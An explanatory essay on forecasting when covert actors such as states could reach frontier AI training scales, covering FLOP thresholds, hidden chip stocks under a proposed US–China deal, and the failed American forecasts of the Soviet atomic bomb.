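# Forecasting when covert actors will reach frontier AI training scales

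## The forecast and the quantities it needs

Forecasts of covert AI training estimate when a state, firm or group that hides its computing capacity will be able to train an AI model of a given size. Training a model takes vast amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips, and models trained with more arithmetic have tended to be more capable. Some governments therefore use the amount of arithmetic to decide which models to monitor. An actor that secretly reached the same scale would avoid this monitoring, and any agreement to limit AI development would depend on a rough estimate of how soon that could happen.

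Analysts disagree about how far to trust a forecast date for covert actors reaching frontier training scales. Some think AI chips can be counted well enough to put bounds on the date. Others point out that dated forecasts about closed states have failed before. A third group replies that intelligence agencies' forecasts, when scored, have been more accurate than their famous failures suggest. China is the best documented case, though the same arithmetic applies to any state or company. The question "when will a covert actor reach the frontier?" is too vague for weighing these views because it doesn't specify who counts as covert or what reaching the frontier means.

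### Covert relative to what

A covert actor is a state, firm or group that conceals the computing capacity it uses to train AI, whether or not it is required to declare that capacity. The definition includes actors with no such requirement because existing duties to declare are narrow and apply to developers.

These duties depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and lets the European Commission adjust the threshold as technology changes. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, current to 27 July 2026.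 Developers must also record how they estimated the figure, as WilmerHale, a law firm, explains in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). California's 2025 law on frontier developers sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

None of this applies to a ministry that trains a model at home for its own use. Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the EU would not apply its rules to models that developers train and release only in other jurisdictions, such as China. A definition of "covert" that required an actor to breach some duty would leave out many of the cases that worry people most.

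The published work describes no rule already in force that requires states to declare their chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a full treaty text, with methods for locating existing AI chips and bringing them under monitoring. A United Nations (2025) brief on the verification of frontier AI treats computing power as one of the most promising things that could be verified. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that states could eventually check each other's compliance, but add that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. A state that hides a cluster (a large group of chips wired together to work on one job) is therefore probably not violating an agreement. That would change if a treaty came into force, and the state's reasons for hiding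 the cluster might change too.

Baker and colleagues also distinguish two ways to hide. An actor can conceal the hardware, in an unknown data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips, or it can misreport what runs in a publicly known data centre that it owns. Both are covert under the definition above.

Ordinary commercial secrecy is different from hiding computing capacity. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the most capable systems are now also the least transparent, and their developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. But Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases underlie much of this field, tracks large AI data centres through satellite imagery and permits. A company whose campuses appear in this tracking has not hidden its capacity, even if no outsider knows how many FLOP it used to train its latest model.

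### From chips to FLOP

An outsider can estimate training compute from the model or from the machines. The first method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by about six. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes out at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which is also the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models. A forecaster who is asking about a covert project knows neither number, and usually the model does not exist yet. That leaves the machines:

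training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is how fast the chip could run if it never waited. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves, and it falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. The standard reference chip is Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives it a peak of 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or about 10^15, and uses a utilisation range of 20 to 60%, based on past runs.

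At 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, one H100 does 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5×10^19 FLOP a day. Over 100 days, Epoch AI's starting assumption for the largest models, each chip does 3.5×10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s. That hardware would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion at the $24,000 to $48,000 per chip that Epoch assumes for the H100 in 2023, with servers and networking included. Epoch puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Matching it in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s.

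The same sum under other assumptions gives quite different answers (H100s needed, rounded):

| Training compute | 100 days, 20% utilisation | 100 days, 40% | 100 days, 60% | 270 days, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 5,800 | 2,900 | 1,900 | 1,100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 58,000 | 29,000 | 19,000 | 11,000 |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 289,000 | 145,000 | 96,000 | 54,000 |

The last column matters more for covert actors than for commercial ones. Epoch AI estimates that developers seeking the most performance per dollar should train for at most about nine months, and notes that competition to release models often pushes companies towards shorter runs. A covert project with no product to launch may accept a longer run. With nine months and 60% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP requires about 7,000 H100s, an eighth of the number in the most pessimistic cell of the middle row. Any estimate of the chips needed for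 10^26 FLOP therefore depends on assumptions about the length of the run and the developer's engineering skill.

Number formats add some further uncertainty. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, but Epoch AI is unsure how much of this gain developers capture in practice. Its starting point fits either 16-bit training at 50% utilisation or 8-bit training at 25%, which give the same speed.

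The formula covers one successful run, but a project also needs computing power for experiments and failed attempts, which raises the total. Kumar and Manning assume that, across the whole industry, only 40% of AI computing power in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models for release, and the rest goes to research experiments, serving users and other work. A covert project would have few users to serve, so its overhead is probably smaller than that split implies, but not zero. The figure of 29,000 chips is therefore best read as the size of the final run alone.

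Real stocks mix different chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same computing power. For example, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* counts them as 2 million H100e, or 2.5 each. The conversion lets analysts compare smuggled older chips with a shipment of new ones. But it is a poor guide to whether the chips can work together, because memory and the links between chips also limit a training run, and 29,000 H100e in fifty warehouses do not make a 29,000-chip cluster. Estimates of how many H100e a covert actor could get run as low as 1.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* attributes that figure to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks inspectors would fail to trace that share under a US–Chinese deal.

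### A line that stays put and one that moves

"Reaching the frontier" can mean passing a fixed threshold or matching frontier training scale. A fixed threshold is a set amount of training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. Frontier training scale is the training compute of the largest runs at a given date, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, an actor who hid 145,000 H100s and matched Grok 4's run would need more than 700,000 to keep up a year later. Meanwhile, 10^26 FLOP gets cheaper every year as chips improve. It can therefore be certain that a covert actor will eventually pass a fixed threshold, even if the actor never comes near the frontier. A forecast that does not specify its target could be right about one and wrong about the other.

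Some countries already have the capability to reach the lower thresholds. Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, which dates from about mid-2025, has 33 entries, including ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus. Chinese companies evidently have the know-how to train at that scale, so whether someone in China does so in secret depends on intent and access to chips.

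Public data on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP are sparse and rather uncertain. Kumar and Manning counted two publicly available models in April 2025. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list also puts two models above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26. Epoch labels the second estimate speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26, so it may be below 10^26. Grok 4 has since joined them. Several other entries have no figure. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own tests. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4×10^25, so if that figure were too low by the same factor, the true value would be above 10^26.

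These counts are old for such a fast-moving field, and forecasters expect them to grow quickly. Epoch AI's median scenario has 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. For 2030, its conservative scenario gives 61 and its aggressive one 528. Kumar and Manning get a median of 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148, which is apparently about a year behind Epoch's median path. They used a different method, splitting a forecast of the world's total AI computing power among models of different sizes. But they fitted it to Epoch's database, so the rough agreement between the two projections is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Both projections also predate the *AI Index* finding that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024. In Epoch's median scenario, the yearly number grows by 18%.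 Either the projections are too high or developers are disclosing less, and the published totals are not enough to tell which.

Kumar and Manning expect that through 2028, a steady 14 to 16 models a year will exceed a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. This threshold rises with the largest run, so the group above it stays small, while more and more ordinary models cross the fixed threshold.

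None of these numbers provides a base rate for hidden runs. Epoch AI states that its data exclude models that have not been publicly revealed, and that the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known. That is a fair assumption for companies that depend on selling access to their models, but by definition it doesn't hold for covert projects. The database would look the same whether there were five such projects or none. The counts are still indirectly relevant, because if more than 200 known models pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030, the skills needed to train one will presumably have spread to many more people, some of whom a covert actor could hire.

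### Owning, starting, finishing and being found out

Suppose an analyst writes that a covert actor "could reach 10^26 FLOP by 2029". The sentence could refer to any of four events.

The actor may by then own enough chips, or control them through front companies and rented servers. But a run cannot start until someone has installed the chips with power, cooling and a network that lets them work as one machine. With 29,000 H100s, the run then takes another 100 days, if it finishes at all. Each step requires the one before, so for any date the probability of having enough chips is at least as high as the probability of having started the run, which is at least as high as the probability of having finished it. A forecaster who reports the probability of having enough chips as the probability of having finished will therefore predict completion too early.

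Discovery has no fixed place in this order. It can happen while the chips are still crossing a border, years after the training run, or never, so the delay between a covert run and its discovery has no upper limit. Even open developers announce their models some time after doing the work. Epoch AI allows for this in its cost estimates by assuming that firms use the computing power for a model several months before its release.

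Which event matters depends on who is using the forecast. An inspector wants warning before the chips are installed, when it is easiest to intervene. A defence ministry cares more about the end of the run, because it worries about what the finished model can do. Anyone scoring the forecast afterwards has to use the date of discovery, because discovery is the only one of the four events that reliably leaves a public trace. If the actor finishes in 2028 and the world learns of it in 2035, a forecast of 2028 will look like a false alarm until then.

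### Two probabilities multiplied

All of this assumes that there is a project. Often there may be none, and so the forecast has to be a product:

P(finished by date T) = P(a project exists) × P(finished by T, if a project exists)

"Exists" here means the actor sets up such a project at some point in the forecast period. The same form works for owning, starting or being found out, with a matching change to the second factor.

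Reporting a single most probable date can hide large differences in estimated risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a certain state runs a covert project at all. If it does, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it has finished a 10^26 FLOP run by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2032. Asked for a date, she says 2029. Yet her probability that the run has happened by the end of 2029 is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, and by the end of 2032 it is still only 27%. Because she gives only a 30% chance that the project exists, there is no date by which she thinks the run is more likely than not to have happened. A colleague who agrees with her except that he puts the chance of a project at 90% will also say 2029, but his probability that the run has happened by the end of that year is 45%, three times hers.

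The date also doesn't show the spread of the second factor. Another forecaster might have the same 2029 midpoint but put the chance of a finish by the end of 2027 at 30% rather than 10%, because he takes seriously the chance that the actor already has its chips. For a government deciding what to do next year, that disagreement matters more than the shared midpoint.

The forecast also depends on the number of possible actors, because the chance that at least one succeeds can be much higher than the chance that any particular one does. If five actors each have a 5% chance of finishing a run by some date, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Assuming independence probably overstates this figure, since the same smuggling routes and the same enforcement effort would affect several actors together.

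Estimating the two factors separately also shows where better information would help, and new evidence can change one without changing the other. The chance that a project exists depends on motive, politics and secrecy, while the chance that it has finished depends much more on chips, electricity and time, which outsiders can at least partly measure. If an analyst can narrow the second factor to between 40 and 60% but can only put the first between 10 and 50%, their product ranges from 4 to 30%. Counting chips mainly helps narrow the second factor, and even pinning that factor down to exactly 50% would only shrink the range to between 5 and 25%.

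## The view that counting chips can bound the date

An analyst can put an upper limit on the number of AI chips a government could have hidden without knowing its intentions. She adds up the AI chips that the world's factories have made and subtracts those with a known owner. No covert actor could hold more than the remainder, which limits the size of its training runs. If she also knows roughly how fast the remainder grows, she can estimate the earliest date a covert actor could carry out a run that is currently too large for it. Most of the evidence comes from manufacturers and their customers, so a secretive state has little control over it.

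### A ceiling by subtraction

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that the count has to cover only a few companies. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think that frontier AI chip factories are too large and complex for anyone to build one covertly today, and they expect this to stay true for some years.

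Sales records then show where most of the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China, while 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

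Strict subtraction gives 4.5 million, and the estimate of one million reflects a judgement about how much more tracing could achieve. The lower estimate also depends on the known companies hiding nothing, but a firm could appear in the sales records while lending its chips to a secret government project.

Searching for buildings accounts for far fewer chips than tracking sales does. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers about 15% of the 20.2 million, though it only aims to include large, visible sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of more than 500 systems compiled from public sources, covers an estimated 10 to 20% of what exists. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves, from production through any resale. They think a state could probably hide clusters of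 5,000 AI chips each, "if they have the chips to begin with". The counting view depends on that condition, because getting unrecorded chips is much harder than hiding them afterwards.

The case is somewhat stronger for large sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats data centres with more than 100,000 H100e as hard to hide, and estimates that inspectors could locate the large ones within days or weeks. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 10,000 H100e draw about 10 megawatts, so a million would draw about a gigawatt. A covert actor with that many chips would have to explain a gigawatt load at one site or spread the chips over many smaller sites, which makes training harder.

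A million missing chips, each counted as one H100, could carry out a training run of about 3.4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. That is about seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. So with a ceiling of a million chips, public records cannot currently rule out a covert run as large as the largest known one, and the earliest date a covert actor could reach 10^26 FLOP has already passed. The ceiling does rule out a 100-day run of 10^29 FLOP, which would take about 29 million H100s. Counting chips can therefore bound the date only for training runs well above the size the missing chips could already support.

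### The AI Futures Project's model

The most developed estimate of a hidden stock of chips comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. *AI 2040* calls this scenario Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan fails if China can keep enough chips outside the audited sites, so the group wrote a supplement on covert projects.

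The calculation starts from the world's stock of chips, which the scenario projects will be about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, with about half used for AI research and development. The total is about ten times the number of chips that Epoch has counted so far. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier forecast by the same group, projected 18 million for 2025, 40 million for 2026 and 100 million for 2027.

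The second step is to estimate the share that China could divert before the deal begins. Readers discussing *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post by a member of the group, quoted the supplement's estimate. It assumes that China starts a competently run effort a year before the deal and that the US carries out the plan's policies competently. The group's 80% interval is that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute without giving the US "unambiguous evidence of violation".

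Secret production could add to the stock. Under the plan, auditors from the other side work in the chip factories and check that every new chip goes to a monitored data centre. If the audits work, and if Koopmanschap and Barten are right that covert factories are infeasible, secret production adds little. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that once new chips cannot leave tracked channels, inspectors only have to search for hidden ones at the start of the agreement. Losses would shrink the stock, because chips fail and a hidden project would struggle to replace them. These losses matter little for a training run in the first few months but a great deal for a project that lasts ten years.

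The group's median estimate for a covert project is 1.5 million H100e, and the follow-up post's author specifies in the discussion that this is "before accounting for detection". The interval excludes only efforts for which the US gets unambiguous evidence while the chips are being diverted. It still includes projects that spies or inspectors would find later, when the chips are running. The group thinks spies or inspectors would very likely find a project of this size, but it is less sure of this than of its claim that better technology would settle the question by 2040.

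A forecaster should account for detection as a probability, not as a reduction in the stock. If inspectors have a 70% chance of finding the project, there is a 30% chance that 1.5 million H100e stay hidden. Recording the stock as 450,000 would be a mistake, because the project does not have that many chips whether or not inspectors find it.

### Reconciling the published figures

The group and its commentators have given several numbers for the hidden stock, which look inconsistent because they are on different scales. The table puts them on the same scale, assuming that the world has 200 million H100e when the deal begins. The last column gives the largest training run each stock could carry out in 100 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic.

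| Figure | Share of world stock | H100e | Run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 | 7×10^26 FLOP |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 1.7×10^27 FLOP |
| Median before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 5×10^27 FLOP |
| Top of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 1×10^28 FLOP |
| Chips that inspectors fail to trace | 1.5% | 3 million | 1×10^28 FLOP |

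The scenario's project has 500,000 chips, a third of the group's own median estimate. That number is well inside the interval, but anyone who takes it as the group's forecast will underestimate the threat.

The group expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips, and Astral Codex Ten describes the remaining 1.5% as what China could hide with maximum effort. That figure is just above the top of the interval and is apparently a worst case. The wording is ambiguous, because Astral Codex Ten also says that 98.5% of China's chips would be in audited sites. If the 1.5% referred only to China's chips, the hidden stock would be many times smaller. The supplement refers to the world's compute, so the 1.5% is more likely a share of the world total. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for the plan, put about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that states could declare. Their estimate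 concerns where chips are, so the other 1% is not necessarily hidden.

The median is surprisingly close to the top of the interval. An estimate symmetric on a log scale between 0.1% and 1.4% would have a median near 0.37%, or about 750,000 H100e. The group's median of 1.5 million is twice that. Either the group thinks large diversions are more likely than small ones, or its figure includes something besides diverted chips, such as secret production.

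In its first 100 days, each of the five chip stockpiles in the table could exceed Grok 4's estimated 5×10^26 FLOP. This is compatible with the group's reassurance, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to matter, because the group is asking when the covert project could give China a decisive advantage by reaching an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems would speed up AI research so much that each advance accelerates the next.

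The argument for the decade depends on how much fewer chips slow research. The follow-up post gives the group's best guess that an intelligence explosion would be six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A covert project with 3 million H100e would have about 3% of the 100 million that open developers use for research. Extending the estimate to that ratio makes the project about 15 times slower, with a range of roughly 7 to 24. An explosion that would take open developers a year would then take the covert project about 15 years.

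This extension goes well beyond the single factor of ten in the group's estimate and assumes the project gets no outside help. The group admits that algorithms would leak to covert projects, so its plan lets open developers add chips but heavily restricts new algorithms. The decade is therefore much less certain than the chip count. The more modest claim, that 1.5 million H100e could do about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, depends only on arithmetic and a working cluster.

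### From an error in the stock to an error in the date

Nobody expects the count to be exact, so it matters how much a wrong count would move the date. Suppose a covert actor has S H100e today and its stock grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has S × g^t. If a run needs N H100e, the actor reaches that number when

t = ln(N / S) / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Now suppose the true stock is k times the analyst's estimate. Replacing S with k × S brings the date forward by

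shift = ln k / ln g years

The shift does not depend on N, so it is the same for any target that is still in the future. It grows only with the logarithm of the error, which is the best argument that a rough count can still give a useful date.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) provides a realistic k. It estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled to China through 2025, so the high end is 5.5 times the low end. If the stock triples every year, using one end instead of the other shifts the date by ln 5.5 / ln 3, or about 1.6 years. For example, a run of 10^28 FLOP needs about 2.9 million H100e for 100 days. An actor who controlled all of the smuggled chips would have enough in about 2.1 years starting from the low end, or about half a year starting from the high end.

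Tripling is a fast rate. AI 2027 breaks growth in the world's AI compute into better chips (1.35 times a year) and more of them (1.65 times), which multiply to about 2.2. The slower the growth, the more a miscount matters, as these shifts in years show:

| Size of the error | Stock grows 1.2× a year | 2.2× a year | 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| k = 5.5 | 9.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
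| k = 14 | 14.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Number formats alone can cause a factor-of-2 error, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100e by its 8-bit speed and the conversions here use 16-bit speed. The AI Futures Project's 80% interval spans a factor of 14, which becomes 2.4 years of uncertainty about the date if the chip stock triples each year.

Errors about the training run shift the forecast date just as errors in the chip count do. The number of H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP ranges from about 7,000 to 58,000, and at threefold annual growth that eightfold range adds another 1.9 years of uncertainty. An analyst who only counts chips could therefore still be almost two years out because she misjudged how well the engineers would use them.

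The formula works for fixed thresholds. But if the frontier grows fivefold a year, an actor who starts behind and only triples its chip stock each year will never catch up as long as both growth rates hold. This is a much stronger conclusion than a date, and counting chips is enough to support it.

The formula also fails if a deal cuts off the supply of new chips. The stock then stops growing, and developers can only do a bigger run by training for longer. At 40% utilisation, 1.5 million H100e do about 5×10^25 FLOP a day and would take over five years to reach 10^29. The scenario's 500,000 would take 16 years. An error in the estimated stock therefore multiplies the training time, whereas with a growing stock it only shifts the date. Few developers would accept runs that long. In nine months, 1.5 million H100e could do about 1.4×10^28 FLOP. Under a deal that worked, the chip count would give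 a maximum size for covert runs, and there would be little reason to expect that maximum to become much larger later.

### How much an open project could do

A covert project should not be able to outdo an open, heavily funded government project. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the United States could complete a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, using roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, if its government pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of GDP as at the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

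Berg and Ho reached their headline figure by two routes. The first uses the Apollo programme's peak spending of 0.8% of GDP, equal to about $244 billion a year today. Three years of that spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2×10^29 FLOP. The second extends the trend in Nvidia's revenue and assumes that the US keeps its share of the world's chips. It gives about 27 million H100e and a run of about 3×10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho assume 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. With the 16-bit conversion used for the covert stocks, 27 million H100e give about 9×10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 5×10^27 FLOP for the AI Futures Project's median.

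On a like-for-like basis, the open project has 18 times as many chips as that median. A hidden stock of 1.5 million would take about 2.6 years to reach the same size if it tripled each year, and about 3.7 years if it grew 2.2-fold each year. The difference in electricity use is even clearer. Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. They think the US could supply this by concentrating gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027 and using emergency powers to put the project's orders first. A government could not easily do either in secret.

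The estimate is a generous upper bound for covert actors, since it describes the country with the best access to chips and doesn't specify how secret the project would be. But it may be too low as a limit for an open US project. AI 2027 forecast 100 million H100e worldwide for 2027, about four times the estimate's 27 million. If that forecast is right and most of those chips are in the US, the government could gather many more than 27 million.

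Several other assumptions could make the estimate too high. Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan might both start such a project and cut off its chips. A developer also has to run smaller experiments before attempting a run of this size, and extra money does little to shorten them. Berg and Ho do not predict that the project will happen, but their estimate is still a useful check on claims about covert runs. A forecaster who expects a secret run of 10^29 FLOP before 2028 is assuming that a hidden project can match an open national one.

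### What the ceiling depends on

In the AI Futures Project's follow-up post, the author writes that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, that they still have substantial uncertainty, and that more work could improve the analysis significantly. This is a reason to use the whole interval instead of the median, but the estimate is still worth keeping because even a fourteenfold range excludes a great deal. If the interval is right, there is only about a 10% chance that China could divert more than 2.8 million H100e in this way, which is 1.4% of what everyone else would have.

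Some critics think the group worries too much, partly because GPUs mostly break after about five years of use and a hidden project could not easily buy more. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, 1.5 million would shrink to about 490,000 after five years and 160,000 after ten. A project that needed more than a decade to matter would lose most of its chips first. This is a good reply to fears of a slow, secret intelligence explosion, but it doesn't apply to a 100-day training run that starts as soon as the chips are installed.

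The same critics doubt that either government would attempt a secret project. They argue that if both feared AI enough to sign such a deal, neither would want one, and each would expect spies to find it and the other side to bomb it. Supporters of the plan answer that each country could still gain power by building a stronger AI than is good for both, so each would still be tempted to cheat despite its fear. Counting chips cannot settle this dispute, because it is about whether a secret project exists.

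A hidden stock of chips also matters more when everyone else has fewer. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs gains little if audited data centres hold 200 million H100e. The same project might be the most powerful in existence if the rest of the world had dismantled its AI chips and factories, an option some prefer to Plan A.

The bound depends most on the assumption of a cooperative inspection regime. Koopmanschap and Barten's million missing chips are about 5% of the present total, while the AI Futures Project's median estimate is 0.75%. If 5% were still missing when the world had 200 million H100e, the hidden stock would be 10 million, nearly seven times the group's median. By the formula, the date would then come about 1.7 years earlier at threefold annual growth. To get from 5% to 0.75%, the US and China would need a regime that does not yet exist, with customer records, factory audits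 and competent enforcement for at least a year before the deal.

People who design verification systems tend to assume that chips can be tracked. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking how rival states use their AI chips, objected that the scheme needs chip tracking that both sides trust, since a government could otherwise work with its own companies to build data centres unknown to the inspectors. The author agreed and called the problem very important, but left it out of scope because he thinks the solutions are more political than technical. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise do not model how the US and China would check each other's enforcement at home. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that it is a significant challenge to be confident that no party is running a secret project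 on undeclared chips, and relies on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections to provide that confidence.

A head start of more than a year would also weaken the estimate. Diverted chips can accumulate long before negotiations begin, since a government that expected a deal in 2029 would have no reason to wait until 2028 to start diverting them. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, which would by itself be 0.3% of the scenario's 200 million. However, many of those chips presumably run ordinary commercial work, and tracing might recover them.

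China also makes some of its own AI chips. Outsiders can trace TSMC's output through its foreign customers and suppliers, but they can only estimate a Chinese factory's output unless inspectors are inside. Subtracting the known chips from total production gives a ceiling on hidden chips only if the production figure is right. American estimates of when the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb were wrong partly because they assumed too small a supply of uranium.

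## The view that closed states defeat dated forecasts

The sceptics' best example is the Soviet uranium estimate, a careful count that misled the people who made it. They argue that a closed state hides the facts on which a ceiling depends, so analysts fill the gap with old data and their own country's experience, then trust the result too much. The first Soviet and Chinese atomic tests support this view. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, nearly four years before the date American analysts thought most probable. China tested its first in October 1964, seven weeks after American analysts had judged that it would probably not do so before the end of the year.

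### How the Soviet estimates got narrower and worse

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analysis office of the early CIA, wrote a single paragraph about the Soviet bomb in October 1946. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) traces how ORE revised its estimated date for the bomb over the next three years. Burr (2009) adds a joint estimate by several agencies from July 1949 in his introduction to a collection of declassified records on the test.

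| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only one production method | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviets tested their bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these. Steury observes that ORE's dates had become more precise and less accurate. The midpoint of the 1946 range is the start of 1952, about 2.3 years after the test. By July 1948 the analysts preferred mid-1953, about 3.8 years after it, so the error had grown by a year and a half over less than two years of further work. The 1946 drafters were also the most candid, calling a ten-year projection "at best educated guesswork". ORE repeated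 the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that October that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the agency's estimate, and the committee's chairman then read out the most probable date. Hillenkoetter's memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), had called mid-1950 only "remotely possible", so he had little basis for treating it as the forecast.

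### Old geology and the American timetable

Many of ORE's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. They had expected to follow Soviet work through published papers, with some help from secret sources. But the Soviet interior ministry, which ran the nuclear sites, kept tightening security. By March 1948, CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. The analysts fell back on things they thought they could measure from outside, above all uranium.

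Every atomic bomb needs uranium, because the explosive is either uranium-235, a rare form that engineers must separate from the rest, or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium fuel. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. The United States and Britain took control of foreign sources, and from April 1946 export controls covered equipment that could help produce uranium. In June 1947 the analysts relied on prewar geological surveys to estimate that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves.

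The analysts based their timetable on American experience. They thought the Soviets had, at most, a very small pilot reactor like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. If the Soviets moved as fast from then on as the Americans had, January 1950 would be the "absolute lower limit" for a bomb. This date can be reconstructed from the American record. The first American test came in July 1945, about 31 months after the first reactor, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950.

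The American timetable from first reactor to first test matched the Soviet one to within a few weeks, although Steury concludes that American experience gave no valid timeline for the Soviets. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, writes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the first Soviet research reactor started on Christmas Day 1946. The first Soviet test followed 32 months later. The match may be partly luck, because espionage sped the Soviets up while poor ore presumably slowed them down. The analysts' mistake here was to date the start of this interval about six months too late.

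A late start explains why even the earliest dates were wrong, but not the 1953 date, which came from a belief that the Soviets would be much slower than the Americans. In March 1948 the analysts assumed that the export controls were working, and judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity for lack of laboratory equipment. Steury thinks this belief in Soviet isolation probably accounts for the slip to 1953.

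Lowenhaupt doubts that the controls achieved much. The United States blocked a Soviet order for vacuum pumps, for example, but he is unsure whether this slowed the bomb at all, and he thinks it forced Soviet-bloc factories to make a wider range of goods themselves. His *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* also describes a Soviet buying group in New York that, despite the controls, acquired about $3 million of goods apparently meant for the atomic programme, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste.

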